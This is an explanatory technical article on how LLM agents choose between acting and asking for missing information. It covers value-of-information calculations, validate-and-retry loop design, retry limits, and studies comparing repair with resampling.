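# How LLM agents decide whether to act or seek more information: retry loops and self-checks inside a model call

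## The choice between acting and asking

A large language model (LLM) produces text. An agent is a program that repeatedly calls an LLM, carries out the actions the model proposes, such as running a search, booking a flight or editing a file, and includes the results in the next call. People usually leave something out when they give an agent a job, so at every step the agent faces an *act-or-ask choice* between acting on the information it has and first getting more from a user, a search or a check. A wrong guess can put someone on the wrong flight, but needless questions waste the user's time and try their patience.

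Some agents have a component dedicated to choosing between acting and asking, but many don't. Their builders either let the model act, check the result and retry if it fails, or instruct it in the prompt to ask when it doesn't know enough. Both approaches are easy to build.

### One request, three designs

An *underspecified request* lacks one or more facts needed to determine the right action. In *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems*, Sun (2026) used the request "Schedule a meeting with Jack at 11:30" in a calendar-scheduling experiment. Each calendar event in the experiment needs a date, a start time, a duration and a list of attendees, so this request is missing the date and the duration.

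The agent would create the event with a tool call. In Anthropic's description of tool use with its Claude models, the model's reply names a tool and its arguments, the developer's code runs the tool, and a second request returns the result to the model. Ordinary code therefore always runs between the model's proposal and any change to the calendar, and that code can include a *validator*, which accepts or rejects an output. A validator for calendar events might check that the date is real and the duration is a whole number of minutes. The software also keeps a *trace*, the stored record of the run's prompts, outputs, tool calls, errors and results. The dashboard in OpenAI's *Tracing* guide, for example, shows each step with its inputs, outputs, duration and status.

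If nobody has planned for missing information, the response depends on the model. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* says that when a prompt leaves out a required argument, Claude Opus is much more likely to notice and ask, while Claude Sonnet might ask or might infer a reasonable value. Some responses fall between asking and acting. *AgentHabit* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents' behavior on everyday tasks, distinguishes agents that ask and wait from those that ask but keep working, and agents that state their assumptions from those that treat a guess as fact. An agent that books Jack for tomorrow and says it assumed the date has acted, but it has also given the user a chance to object.

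A *retry loop* generates an output, validates it and, if it fails, tries again until an output passes or the loop reaches a limit. Sun's prompt for writing the event forbids invented values and requires a null in any field the user hasn't supplied. If the date is missing, a validator that requires four filled fields will reject the event, and the next attempt will have no new information about the date. It makes little difference whether the retry is a *repair*, in which the model sees its failed attempt and the error, or *resampling*, which starts over from the original prompt, because the error message can show that the date is missing but not which date the user meant. If the prompt allows guesses, the loop may end sooner but with a worse result. Tomorrow's date and 60 minutes have the right form, so the validator passes them, and a wrong meeting goes into the calendar as a success.

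A *self-check* is an instruction that tells the model to judge whether it knows enough to act, in the same call that picks its action. Sun's version lists the four things a booking needs and gives the model two possible replies. The model can ask the user about anything missing or unclear, or book the event "when you have everything needed". If the self-check works, the model asks which day and for how long, the user answers, and the next call books the meeting. If the model books the meeting without asking, this prompt-based design has no other check to prevent it.

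An *explicit rule* is a separate component that takes recorded signals and returns the action. In Sun's implementation, a first model call only marks each of the four fields as present or absent. For the Jack request, it should mark two as present and two as absent. Code then divides the number of fields present by four to get 0.5. This is a *sufficiency score*, a recorded estimate of whether the available information is enough to act on. The rule is to book the event if the score is 1.0 and otherwise to ask one question about all the missing fields. After a failed booking, the rule is to ask regardless of the score. A few lines of code choose the action, but the model still reads the request and words the question, and it can make mistakes in either.

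### Where the missing fact is

Asking the user is only one way to get missing information. The agent would probably have to ask the user for the day of the meeting. The duration might be in a searchable store, such as a company handbook that sets meetings at 30 minutes by default. Whether Jack is free at 11:30 depends on his calendar, an outside system whose state may change between checks. If the user had written "the Tuesday after next", the model could work out the date from today's date by reasoning alone.

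How often an agent needs each source depends heavily on the job. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified 19,022 decision steps from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve retail and airline customers using tools and a written policy. Only 10.9% of the steps depended on something only the user could settle, such as a preference. The paper calls the other 89.1% world-side, a category that covers stores of information, outside systems and calculation. The largest group, 6,438 steps, involved identifying the right customer, order or reservation, which an agent can often do from a profile. Another 3,880 required checking current records or other evidence, 596 required checking the policy, and 1,751 required checking arithmetic. In 645 steps, the agent asked the customer something it could have looked up. GPT-5.5 labelled the steps, and the researchers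 reviewed and corrected the labels. Customer service relies on databases, so these proportions won't apply to an assistant that books meetings for one person, which would probably need more information from the user.

Further reasoning is the easiest source to use because it needs no tool and interrupts nobody, but it can only recover facts that the agent already has and has failed to use. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, imagine an agent that sees a Rubik's Cube through an interface showing one face at a time. However long it reasons about that face, it has to turn the cube to learn the colors on the others. *ACCORD* (2026) makes a similar distinction between failures of a standard tool-using agent. In some, the agent changed something before it had obtained the necessary information, and in others it overlooked information already in its context. A second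 attempt may well fix an oversight, but it can only produce another guess when the information was never obtained.

The three designs reach these sources as follows.

| Where the fact is | Retry loop | Self-check | Explicit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Out of reach | Within reach if the prompt offers a question as an action | Within reach if the rule can return "ask" |
| A searchable store | Only if the generating call can itself search | Within reach if the prompt offers a search | Within reach if the rule can return "search" |
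| The state of an outside system | Only what a rejection happens to reveal | Within reach if the prompt offers a lookup | Within reach if the rule can return "look up" |
| Further reasoning | Within reach, on each new attempt | Within reach, inside the call | Within reach if the rule can order another attempt |

In the third row, the retry loop does a little better than its reputation suggests, because it can give the model information from outside. If the calendar rejects the booking because Jack is busy at 11:30, a repair passes that reason on to the model, while resampling discards it.

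The last two columns are nearly the same because what an agent can find out depends on the actions its builders gave it, and hardly at all on which part of the program chooses among them. For example, moving the choice from the prompt into code will not help an agent that has no search tool. Liu and colleagues make the same point about decision theory, where a rule can rank the available ways of getting evidence but cannot add a new one.

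### When a question is worth its cost

The standard account of when to seek information comes from decision theory. Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), studied whether a decision-maker should pay for a sample before acting, and Ronald Howard's "Information Value Theory" (1966) gave the general idea its usual name. The value of a question is the expected value of the best action after the answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus the expected value of the best action now. Asking is worthwhile if this difference exceeds the value lost by asking.

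Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write this out for LLM agents. Let $b(\theta)$ be the probability the agent gives to each thing $\theta$ the user might want, and $U(\theta,a)$ the value of action $a$ if the user wants $\theta$. Acting now is worth

$$V(b)=\max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a).$$

If a question $q$ can bring answers $y$, and $b_y$ is the agent's belief after hearing $y$, then

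$$\mathrm{VoI}(q)=\sum_y P(y\mid q,b)\,V(b_y)-V(b),$$

and the agent asks the question with the largest value net of cost, provided that net value is above zero.

A case with two outcomes makes the trade-off easier to see. Suppose the agent's best guess is right with probability $p$. A right action gains $G$, a wrong one loses $L$, a question costs $c$, and the answer settles the matter completely. Acting now is worth $pG-(1-p)L$ on average. Asking first is worth $G-c$, since the agent then acts correctly for certain. Asking wins when $G-c>pG-(1-p)L$, which simplifies to

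$$(1-p)(G+L)>c.$$

The left side is the chance that the guess is wrong times the full distance between a bad outcome and a good one.

If $p=0.8$, $G=10$, $L=40$ and $c=2$, acting is worth $0.8\times10-0.2\times40=0$ and asking is worth $10-2=8$. An agent that is 80% sure should therefore ask, because a mistake loses four times what a success gains. With the same $G$, $L$ and $c$, acting is better only when $(1-p)\times50$ is less than 2, which means $p$ is above 0.96.

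That cutoff depends on the stakes. If a mistake loses nothing beyond the missed gain ($L=0$), the agent should act above 0.8. If a mistake loses 400, the agent should ask until it is about 99.5% sure. An instruction to ask whenever confidence falls below a fixed figure is therefore a problem, because the right figure for a draft email is wrong for a bank transfer. For the meeting with Jack, suppose the agent's guess of tomorrow has a 50% chance of being right, and its guess of 30 minutes has an independent 70% chance. Then $p$ is 0.35 and, with the original values, acting without asking is worth −22.5. But if this user nearly always books half-hour meetings for the next day, $p$ might be 0.97, and a question would waste the user's time.

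An agent can approximate this calculation. Dong and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the probabilities and restricted the agent to closed questions so the program could go through the possible answers. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, which covered guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, with various penalties for asking a question.

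### What the rule takes for granted

The short formula needs a $p$, which is hard to obtain. Li and colleagues measured their agents' uncertainty from the spread of actions the model considered plausible, and found that the scale of this measure differed between models. An agent built on GLM-4-32B succeeded 33.26% of the time with cutoffs tuned for another model, Qwen3-8B, and 37% of the time with cutoffs tuned for GLM-4-32B itself. Models do seem able to tell that something is missing. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) found that they classed underspecified logic problems as complete only 0.6% of the time, but were much worse at judging how much was missing and at picking out which facts they needed.

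Asking also requires a user who can and will answer. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) had 19 people play an operator who asks an agent for a delivery route or a staff roster and has facts that are missing from the records. After a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would have corrected it. When an LLM with a plain prompt played the operator, only 7% of its replies withheld the fact. The participants had the facts in written notes, so ignorance doesn't explain the difference. They were reacting to a plan, and a direct question may get more out of them. Still, a builder who tests an agent only against simulated users will probably overestimate how much information it will get from people.

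Many real questions have answers that would not change the decision. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois' *ECE 307*, a course on engineering decisions, state that such information is worth nothing, and that perfect information is worth at least as much as any other kind. In one of Tang and colleagues' tasks, learning that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 changes the best route, but learning that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 does not, though the two facts sound equally important. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that only sounded important, so they favored the useful facts only slightly. A fact's value also depends on what else the agent knows. In the same task, a 25-minute limit on rides makes no difference by itself, but it matters once the agent knows the other hidden facts.

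$G$ and $L$ change while the agent works. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave agents a missing fact at set points during a task and recorded how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. On a tool-use benchmark, when the missing fact was about the goal, the success rate was 0.78 if agents received it a tenth of the way through, 0.50 at three tenths and 0.39 at seven tenths, compared with 0.40 if they never received it. A missing input, such as which data source to use, still helped somewhat until about halfway, but agents that received it at nine tenths did worse than those that never did (0.25 against 0.33). The groups behind these figures are small, and in theory free information can never hurt, since an ideal decision-maker could ignore it. However, an agent may not be able to ignore it after building most of the wrong thing.

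### Implicit control

Neither of the two common patterns computes the value of a question, even roughly. A retry loop contains no $p$, $L$ or $c$, only a limit on attempts, which caps the resources used without comparing them to any gain. A self-check like Sun's requires the model to have everything it needs, whether a mistake would be trivial or ruinous. The model may weigh the stakes as it writes, but it doesn't output a number that code could compare with $c$. Sun's explicit rule doesn't do the calculation either, since it requires all four fields however little harm a wrong guess would do, but the calculation could be added there.

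Sun describes control in both common patterns as *implicit*, meaning that no separate, recorded step maps an assessment to an action. In the self-check, the same model call produces both the judgment that the agent knows enough and the decision to go ahead. The retry loop has no step that assesses whether the agent knew enough to act. Its code does record a test and act on the result, but the validator tests an output that already exists, and a rejection can lead only to another attempt or to giving up. For the Jack request, the explicit rule would record in the trace that the date and duration were absent, that the score was 0.5, and that the resulting action was to ask.

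## Building a validate-and-retry loop

A validate-and-retry loop takes about ten lines of code. In this version, an agent turns a user's request into a calendar event:

```
messages = [instructions, schema, request]

repeat at most max_attempts times:
    reply = call_model(messages)
    event, errors = parse(reply)
    if there are no errors:
        errors = validate(event)
    if there are no errors:
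        return event
    add reply and errors to messages

report failure
```

The *schema* describes the form the output must take, usually as a list of fields with a type and limits for each. The `parse` step turns the model's text into data, and the `validate` step checks the data against the rules. Python libraries such as Instructor and Pydantic AI provide this loop. Both use Pydantic, a library that checks data against declared types, so a builder only has to declare the event's fields and set a few options.

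### The choices at each step

A builder first decides how to give the model the schema. Pydantic's *Output* describes three ways to do this in Pydantic AI. By default, the library presents the schema as the parameters of a special tool, and the model answers by calling it. In native mode, the model's provider forces the text to match the schema. In prompted mode, the schema is just part of the instructions. This works with every model, but it is often the least reliable mode because nothing forces the model to comply.

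A validator is still needed when the model is forced to follow a format. Builders usually describe the format in JSON Schema, a standard for specifying the structure of JSON, a common text format for exchanging data between programs. Verma (2026) points out in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* that JSON Schema can't express checks that compare one field with another. The validator therefore has to check a rule such as "a meeting must end after it starts" once the model has finished writing.

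Models often put their JSON inside a code fence, the pair of triple-backtick lines that marks a block of code. A strict parser rejects such a reply, while a forgiving one removes the fence and parses the JSON.

The validator can check almost anything code can compute, such as whether the duration is a whole number, whether it falls between 5 and 480 minutes, or whether the calendar has room for the meeting. It can also call a model to judge what code can't. *Simulate to Generalize* (Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does both. In it, an LLM imitates the responses of apps to produce training data for agents. Code first compares each response with its schema and returns any errors to the model. If the response passes, the same LLM judges whether it is consistent with the earlier ones, and the system returns any criticisms to the model too. If the response still doesn't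 pass after a fixed number of refinements, the system declares a failure. Checking the schema first makes sense because it takes almost no compute, while a judgment requires another model call.

The builder chooses what the loop sends back to the model after rejecting a reply. Instructor's *Retry Mechanisms* shows a message that lists each faulty field and the rule it broke, followed by an instruction to fix the errors. The pseudocode also sends back the rejected reply, which can help or hurt depending on the task. The builder must also choose which steps the loop may repeat, because a step that has already changed something outside the program needs a check before it runs again.

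Finally, the builder sets the cap on retries, and the default differs between libraries. As of September 2026, Pydantic's *Retries* listed Pydantic AI's default as one retry for the final output and one for each tool, so each gets at most two attempts. Instructor also leaves the first attempt out of its count, so a setting of 2 allows at most three attempts, according to its *Retry Logic with Tenacity*. Instructor's default is 3 in the function signature in its *API Reference* but 0 in the table in its retry guide, so it's safer to set the number explicitly.

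### What counts as a failure

The loop treats an output as a failure only if the validator rejects it. It therefore accepts mistakes that no rule covers and rejects correct outputs that break an overly strict rule.

Suppose a user writes, "Schedule a meeting with Jack on Tuesday at 11:30." The prompt, like Sun's, requires null for anything the user hasn't supplied, but the validator requires the duration to be a whole number of minutes. The loop might run like this:

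1. The model fills in the date, start time and attendees and puts null for the duration.
2. The validator rejects the event with the error "duration: must be a whole number."
3. The model sees the error and returns the same event with a duration of 30.
4. The validator accepts the event, and the agent books half an hour.

The first reply was better because the null correctly showed that the user hadn't given a duration. To satisfy the error message, the model then had to make up a number, and the program that receives the event can't distinguish that guess from a duration the user chose.

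This example is made up, and it's unclear how often real loops do the same thing. Verma's study of almost 4,000 attempts couldn't have detected it, because the study tested whether outputs fit their schemas, not whether their content was correct.

The libraries' documentation contains similar cases. In a demonstration by Pydantic, a user asks "Who is John?" and the agent looks up "John". The lookup tool rejects any name without a space and returns a request for the full name. The next call looks up "John Doe", which passes even though the user never gave a surname. This shows that the loop can accept an invented name, but it isn't evidence that a model would invent one, because the programmer scripted both calls. In Instructor's basic example, the input lists a pen at a price of −5 and the validator requires a price above 0, so no retry can both match the input and pass validation.

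A builder can prevent some of these inventions by giving the model a valid way to leave a field open. In an example from Pydantic, an agent that extracts the dimensions of a box may return either a complete box or plain text. When the user writes "The box is 10x20x30", the agent asks for the units, and the validator has nothing to reject. This design relies on the model to detect missing information, as a self-check does. Alternatively, the schema can allow a null duration, and ordinary code can prompt the user whenever the duration is null, which is close to Sun's explicit rule.

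The validator can also check more. In one Instructor example, the model must support a claim with a quotation, and the validator rejects the quotation unless those exact words appear in the source text. A calendar agent could do the same, with an extra field for the user's words that gave the duration. But the request contains "11:30", so a model that quoted "30" as the source of a 30-minute duration would pass.

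Rules can also be too strict. One of Verma's schemas required identifiers to start with a lower-case letter. For an entity whose name was a street address, a GPT-5.6 model returned `888_7th_avenue`, which was faithful to the name but broke the rule. Length limits caused more failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 28 of 178 attempts, and 18 of those failures were text fields that were slightly too long, such as answers of 417 to 500 characters where the limit was 400. When Verma raised the limits and revalidated the same stored outputs, all 18 passed, and the failure rate fell from 15.7% to 5.6%.

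A builder who sees a high failure rate should therefore look at the rejected outputs before changing the model or the prompt. The failures are real if the limit exists because a longer answer would not fit on a screen. But if somebody picked 400 only because it is a round number, the retries don't improve the answers.

### Errors that hide other errors

In the pseudocode, validation runs only after parsing succeeds, so a reply with both kinds of error produces a message about only the parsing error. Verma measured how often this happens.

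The study used a program that answers questions in three steps. One model call lists the people, places and things involved, a second gathers facts about them, and a third writes the answer. Each step had its own schema, which was stated in the prompt. If the output didn't match the schema, the program retried the step up to three times with the validation error appended. Nine OpenAI and Anthropic models made 3,997 attempts at these steps, and 1,126 of them failed.

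A code fence around the JSON accounted for 681 of the failures. When Verma deleted the fences and validated the contents, only 48.0% passed. Of the 354 that still failed, 327 had a field that was too long, 26 broke a pattern and one lacked a field. The model had received no feedback on these problems because the strict parser had stopped at the fence and returned an error about invalid JSON.

Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 640 of the 681 fenced outputs, and the hidden errors used up retries. All 475 of its first attempts had a fence. On the second attempt, 240 passed and 165 still had a fence. From the third attempt on, no output had a fence, and every failure was a length violation. The loop got a valid output in 451 of the 475 cases. In the other 24, the same field was too long in all four attempts, but in 23 of them only one of the three error messages mentioned length.

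Verma recommends removing the fence first, then validating the contents and building the error message from the result. The message would then have included the length violation from the start. Verma didn't test whether this would have fixed the 24 cases, and a model may still exceed a limit it has been told about.

How much this matters depends on the model. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 5's 41 fenced outputs hid another error, and the other seven models produced no fenced failures. Haiku also accounted for 878 of the 1,126 failures; without it, the failure rate per attempt drops from 28.2% to 9.3%. But errors can stay hidden in any loop that checks in stages and reports only the first stage to fail. For instance, code that doesn't compile produces no test results, so fixing the compile error may reveal failing tests.

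Judged by completion alone, the loop worked well. Of 973 runs, 948 completed all three steps, and seven of the nine models completed every run. Haiku ran out of retries in 24 of the 25 incomplete runs. In the other, GPT-4o mini ran out of retries on the only rule that Verma's prompt didn't state, so the model could learn of the rule only by breaking it. Stating every rule in the prompt adds a few words and can save a retry.

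### What the error message should contain

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) compared four kinds of error message. The experiment used 50 small, generated text adventure games, each with three rooms, four objects and a two-step quest. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and the game executed it from the beginning. If the plan failed, the model got an error message and tried again, with at most four model calls per game. Two fairly small open models from 2024 played every game with each kind of message.

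In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command was invalid. The error message could take four forms. The simplest was the game's original error, which said that command 1 was not admissible (the program counts from zero). A fuller message gave the location of the error and the rejected command, "open chest". The other two also listed up to 12 commands that were valid at that point, one in prose and the other in labeled fields. The labeled list included taking the spork from the chest, and after the model received it, its next plan won the game.

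The number of games won out of 50 was as follows.

| Error message | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original error | 14 | 8 |
| Location and rejected command | 18 | 9 |
| Location, rejected command and valid alternatives, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same information in labeled fields | 36 | 29 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the list of alternatives. Pointing to the faulty command helped little, and the models won about as many games with labeled fields as with prose. In every condition, they won only 6 to 11 games on the first call, so most of the difference came from the retries.

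More attempts didn't make up for a poor error message. Ray and Goyal tested limits of four, six and eight calls on a small subset of 15 games. With the original error, which gave the models no new information when they retried, Qwen won 4 games and Llama won 2 at every limit. When the error listed alternatives in labeled fields, raising the limit from four calls to eight took Qwen from 11 wins to 12 and Llama from 9 to 11.

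These games suit the method unusually well because the game engine can list every valid command, and one of them usually leads toward the goal. Stronger models may also need less help to find an alternative. Still, many validators have information that they don't pass on. A calendar that rejects 11:30 because Jack is busy could list the times when he is free. Similarly, when a model calls a tool that doesn't exist, Pydantic's error message lists the available tools.

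When a request doesn't specify a duration, listing the valid options in the error message could make things worse. If the message gives 15, 30, 45 and 60 minutes, the model's next attempt will almost certainly pass, but it is no more likely to match what the user wanted, because the list only shows which values the validator accepts.

A retry loop also depends on the validator catching errors. Ray and Goyal tested this on 15 programming tasks from HumanEval, a standard set of small coding problems. The validator ran one visible test for each task, and the full set of tests stayed hidden until the end. Qwen's first answer passed the visible test on all 15 tasks, so the loop stopped after one call each time. Fourteen of those answers also passed the hidden tests, but the visible test had missed an error in the other one. Because the loop never retried, the score was the same for all four kinds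 of error message.

### When to stop

A loop without a limit can run indefinitely if the model never produces an acceptable output. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for such loops in 6,549 Python projects that use LLM agents. Their program traced the paths by which the result of one model call can trigger another, and checked whether any firm limit applied to the whole path. It raised 74 alerts, and the researchers read the code and confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects. Retries without a limit accounted for 17 of the loops, repeated tool calls for 16 and conversations between agents for 14.

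LiteRAG's planner asks a model for a plan until it gets one that the program can parse and accept. The code discards parsing errors and calls the model again, with no limit on attempts, time or tokens (the units of text that providers bill for). A customer-service assistant published by NVIDIA has a similar problem. If the model returns an empty reply, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and tries again. Each failure makes the conversation longer, so each call costs more than the last.

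About 0.7% of the projects searched are affected. The true share is probably higher, since the researchers later found seven loops that their program had missed, and it wasn't designed to recognize every kind. But they identified code that could run forever without measuring how often it does, and most models will eventually return something that parses.

The popular frameworks already let developers limit the number of steps or turns. Hou and colleagues attribute the problem to developers who leave the limits out, switch them off or put them in the wrong place. For example, if an agent is limited to ten turns but an outer loop restarts it after every poor answer, each restart allows another ten turns, so the outer loop needs its own limit.

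Even a well-placed retry limit may not count what the builder expects. Pydantic AI counts retries separately for each tool and resets the count after a success, so a tool that alternates between failure and success can fail many times without exceeding a limit of one retry. Each tool name the model invents also gets its own count, so a model that invents a new name each time can keep retrying. A limit on the whole run, 50 model requests by default, stops the loop in both cases.

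Retries at different levels also multiply. The current version of Pydantic's *Retries* gives an example in which the loop allows three attempts at the final answer, the provider's client library sends each request up to three times, and the network layer beneath it makes two tries each time, so one answer can take 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 requests. The client library and network layer handle dropped connections and overloaded servers, where resending the same request is reasonable, and Pydantic recommends enabling retries in only one of them. Eighteen requests is the worst case. In an example from Instructor, a rate-limit error, an invalid reply, a server error and a valid reply take four requests but count as only two attempts by the loop.

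For validation errors, Instructor recommends two or three attempts. That fits Ray and Goyal's finding that additional calls with an uninformative error didn't help, and Verma's results, where the first retry fixed half of Haiku's failures. A token limit is also useful. Instructor can stop retrying once a request has used a set number of tokens, but it checks only between attempts, so the last call can exceed the limit.

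The much-quoted figure that agents waste 90.8% of their retries on tools that don't exist comes from a simulation that never called a model, so it doesn't measure how real agents behave. Towards Data Science's *Your ReAct Agent Is Wasting 90% of Its Retries* reports the simulation, which a 2026 post on tianpan.co cites as a "recent benchmark". The simulated agent was set to invent a tool name 28% of the time and to use exactly three retries on each invented name. It invented 155 names, which account for 465 of the 466 wasted retries. With an assumed rate of 5%, the wasted share drops to 54.7%.

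The article's advice to have code classify an error before deciding whether to retry is still sensible. Calling a nonexistent tool again under the same name will always fail, but a real model may choose a valid tool if the retry prompt lists the available ones. Before each retry, the code can check whether anything relevant will be different, such as the state of a server or the information in the prompt.

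When the loop reaches its limit, the surrounding program has to handle the failure. Pydantic AI raises an error. Instructor's error also includes a record of the failed attempts, with the model's raw replies where available, which a builder can use to ask the user a question. If the duration was null in all three attempts, the program can ask how long the meeting should be, though the two retries were wasted. But if the model returned "30" on the second attempt, the loop ends without an error and the program never asks the user.

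## Deciding whether the model should see its failed attempt

The loop in the previous section adds each rejected reply and its errors to the conversation, so every retry is a repair. Resampling would skip that step and send the original prompt again. Repair lets the model read what went wrong, but it also puts a wrong answer in the prompt, and models often copy it.

### Comparing repair with resampling

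Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, compared several ways of retrying on MBPP+, a benchmark of 378 short Python problems. Qwen2.5-Coder, an open coding model, wrote a program for each problem and had up to eight retries if the program failed. The retries used a temperature of 0.8. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token; at 0, it always picks the most likely one.

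One version of the loop sent the original prompt again. The other three added the failed program, along with either only a notice that it was incorrect, the test output, or the test output and an instruction to diagnose the bug before rewriting. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion (B) parameters.

| Model | No retry | Resampling | Program and notice | Program and test output | Program, test output and diagnosis |
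|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7B | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

Retrying with the test output raised the smallest model's score by 12.2 points over its first attempt, but resampling with the same number of tries raised it by 18.3 points, so repair was 6.1 points worse. The gain over the first attempt doesn't show that feedback helped, because any retry gives the model another chance, and at this temperature it often produces a different program. A test of feedback therefore has to compare repair with resampling at the same number of attempts.

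Repair and resampling can use different numbers of tokens even with the same number of attempts, because a repair prompt contains the old program and its errors. Another fair comparison gives both methods the same number of tokens. In Verma's study, that would only have helped resampling, which used the fewest output tokens at every size.

The bare notice serves as a control because it shows the model its program without any information about the bug. Replacing the notice with real test output added 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points at the three sizes, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

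Verma attributes the disadvantage of repair to *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to an answer already in the prompt. Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% under resampling. Adding solved examples from other problems made no measurable difference, so longer prompts don't seem to be the cause.

The drop in score from showing a model its failed program also depended on how good its first attempts were. In tests that included a second model family, the drop was 13.8 points for a model that solved 20.1% of the problems on its first try, but only 1.9 points for one that solved 70.9%. Sticking to the first program does less harm when that program is nearly right.

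### Measuring the pull toward a failed call

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured this copying in six small models working in a simulated office with tools for contacts, files and calendars. Gumaan inserted a tool call with a typical mistake, such as a date in the wrong format, into the conversation and calculated how likely the model was to write the same call again.

Let $a$ be the failed call, $C$ the conversation before it, and $C_{\text{err}}$ the conversation with the call and its error added. If $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to a piece of text, the *corrective gain* is

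$$G=\log\pi(a\mid C)-\log\pi(a\mid C_{\text{err}}).$$

This is how much the failure lowered the log-probability of repeating the call, so a negative number means the failure made repetition more likely.

Gumaan also scored the call in a third conversation, $C_{\text{neutral}}$, where the tool acknowledged the call without indicating whether it had worked. This splits the change into a copying term and a meaning term:

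$$-G=\underbrace{\log\pi(a\mid C_{\text{neutral}})-\log\pi(a\mid C)}_{\text{copying}}+\underbrace{\log\pi(a\mid C_{\text{err}})-\log\pi(a\mid C_{\text{neutral}})}_{\text{meaning}}.$$

The copying term is the effect of including the call in the conversation, and the meaning term is the additional effect of including the error message.

The gain was negative for all six models and averaged −17.4 in natural-log units. A gain of that size multiplies the odds of each token in the failed call by about 2.8. Copying accounted for 14.5 of the 17.4 (83%). The meaning term accounted for most of the rest, so the error messages also made repetition slightly more likely, perhaps because they repeated the tool's name and arguments. In a second test, on Python programs, the error messages made the models less likely to repeat the failed code, but this effect was far too small to offset the copying.

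Gumaan then compared the probabilities of four calls: the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. At temperature 0, the models would have written the failed call token for token in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. The rate was 43% for the smallest model and zero for two of the others.

Neither a longer error message with a hint about the fix nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls changed the probability of repetition much. Replacing the failed call with a short description, such as a note that an argument was badly formatted, removed 76% of the effect. The program can write this description from its own error data without another model call.

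These figures come from scoring fixed text. To test an agent that chooses its own actions, Gumaan ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on 24 tasks at temperature 0, with up to six steps per task.

| Treatment of a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed actions that repeated an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and its error | 42% | 31% |
| Keep both and add "do not repeat" | 58% | 24% |
| Replace the call with a description | 33% | 16% |
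| Delete the failed step | 33% | 80% |
| Keep both and block exact repeats | 42% | 8% |
| Use a description and block exact repeats | 33% | 7% |

Deleting the failed step caused the most repetition because at temperature 0 the same prompt produces the same call. An agent that makes the same mistake on all six steps scores 83%, so 80% is close to the maximum.

Blocking prevents the model from generating the exact text of a failed call. It cut repetition sharply, but the model didn't solve any more tasks. In one run, the model kept its bad call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. Only the instruction clearly raised the success rate, although it had no clear effect on repetition, and Gumaan doesn't claim to know why. With 24 tasks, each task changes the success rate by about four percentage points.

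The six models had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. SmolLM2 was the only family with more than one size, and its gain went from −23.9 in the smallest version to −13.9 in the largest. The larger versions copied less but didn't make better use of the error message. A line fitted through all six models puts the gain at zero at about 38 billion parameters, but that estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion when one model at a time is left out. Gumaan rejects the line as a forecast and leaves open whether larger models show the effect at all.

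The poor result for deletion conflicts with Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, which recommends clearing the context before every retry. Yang assumes that an agent's first attempt succeeds with probability $p_0$, and that every attempt made with a failure in the context succeeds with a lower probability $p_1$. The chance of success within $K$ attempts is then

$$1-(1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1}.$$

Yang fits this formula to a coding agent that fixed 76.1% of a set of real software bugs on its first attempt and 81.2% within three. If all three attempts had been independent with the same chance of success, the agent would have fixed 98.6%. The formula gives 81.2% when $p_1$ is 0.113.

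But old attempts in the context may not have caused the shortfall. The bugs left after a first attempt are harder than average, so the success rate would drop even if each retry started fresh. Yang reports a similar gap for an agent whose retries did start fresh. It solved 49.5% of its tasks within five attempts, while the same calculation predicts 86.7%. The benefit of clearing the context follows from Yang's assumption that $p_1$ is lower than $p_0$, which these data don't test.

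### Results from larger models

Repair looks better in *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026), which gave four open models up to five attempts at each HumanEval problem. Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% of the problems with repair and 90.9% with resampling. Llama 4 Scout also did better with repair (89.6% against 86.0%), and Qwen3 32B solved 92.7% either way. Only the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, did better with resampling (79.9% against 76.8%). Repair used fewer tokens than resampling for all four models, and less than half as many for Llama 3.3 70B.

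However, as Arimbur acknowledges, the two methods differed in temperature as well as feedback, with repair run at 0 and resampling at 0.8. The token counts aren't comparable either, because resampling drew five programs for every problem while repair stopped at the first success. For the 70B model, that works out to 820 resampling calls at about 280 tokens each and 236 repair calls at about 475 each. A resampling loop that also stopped at the first success would probably have used fewer tokens.

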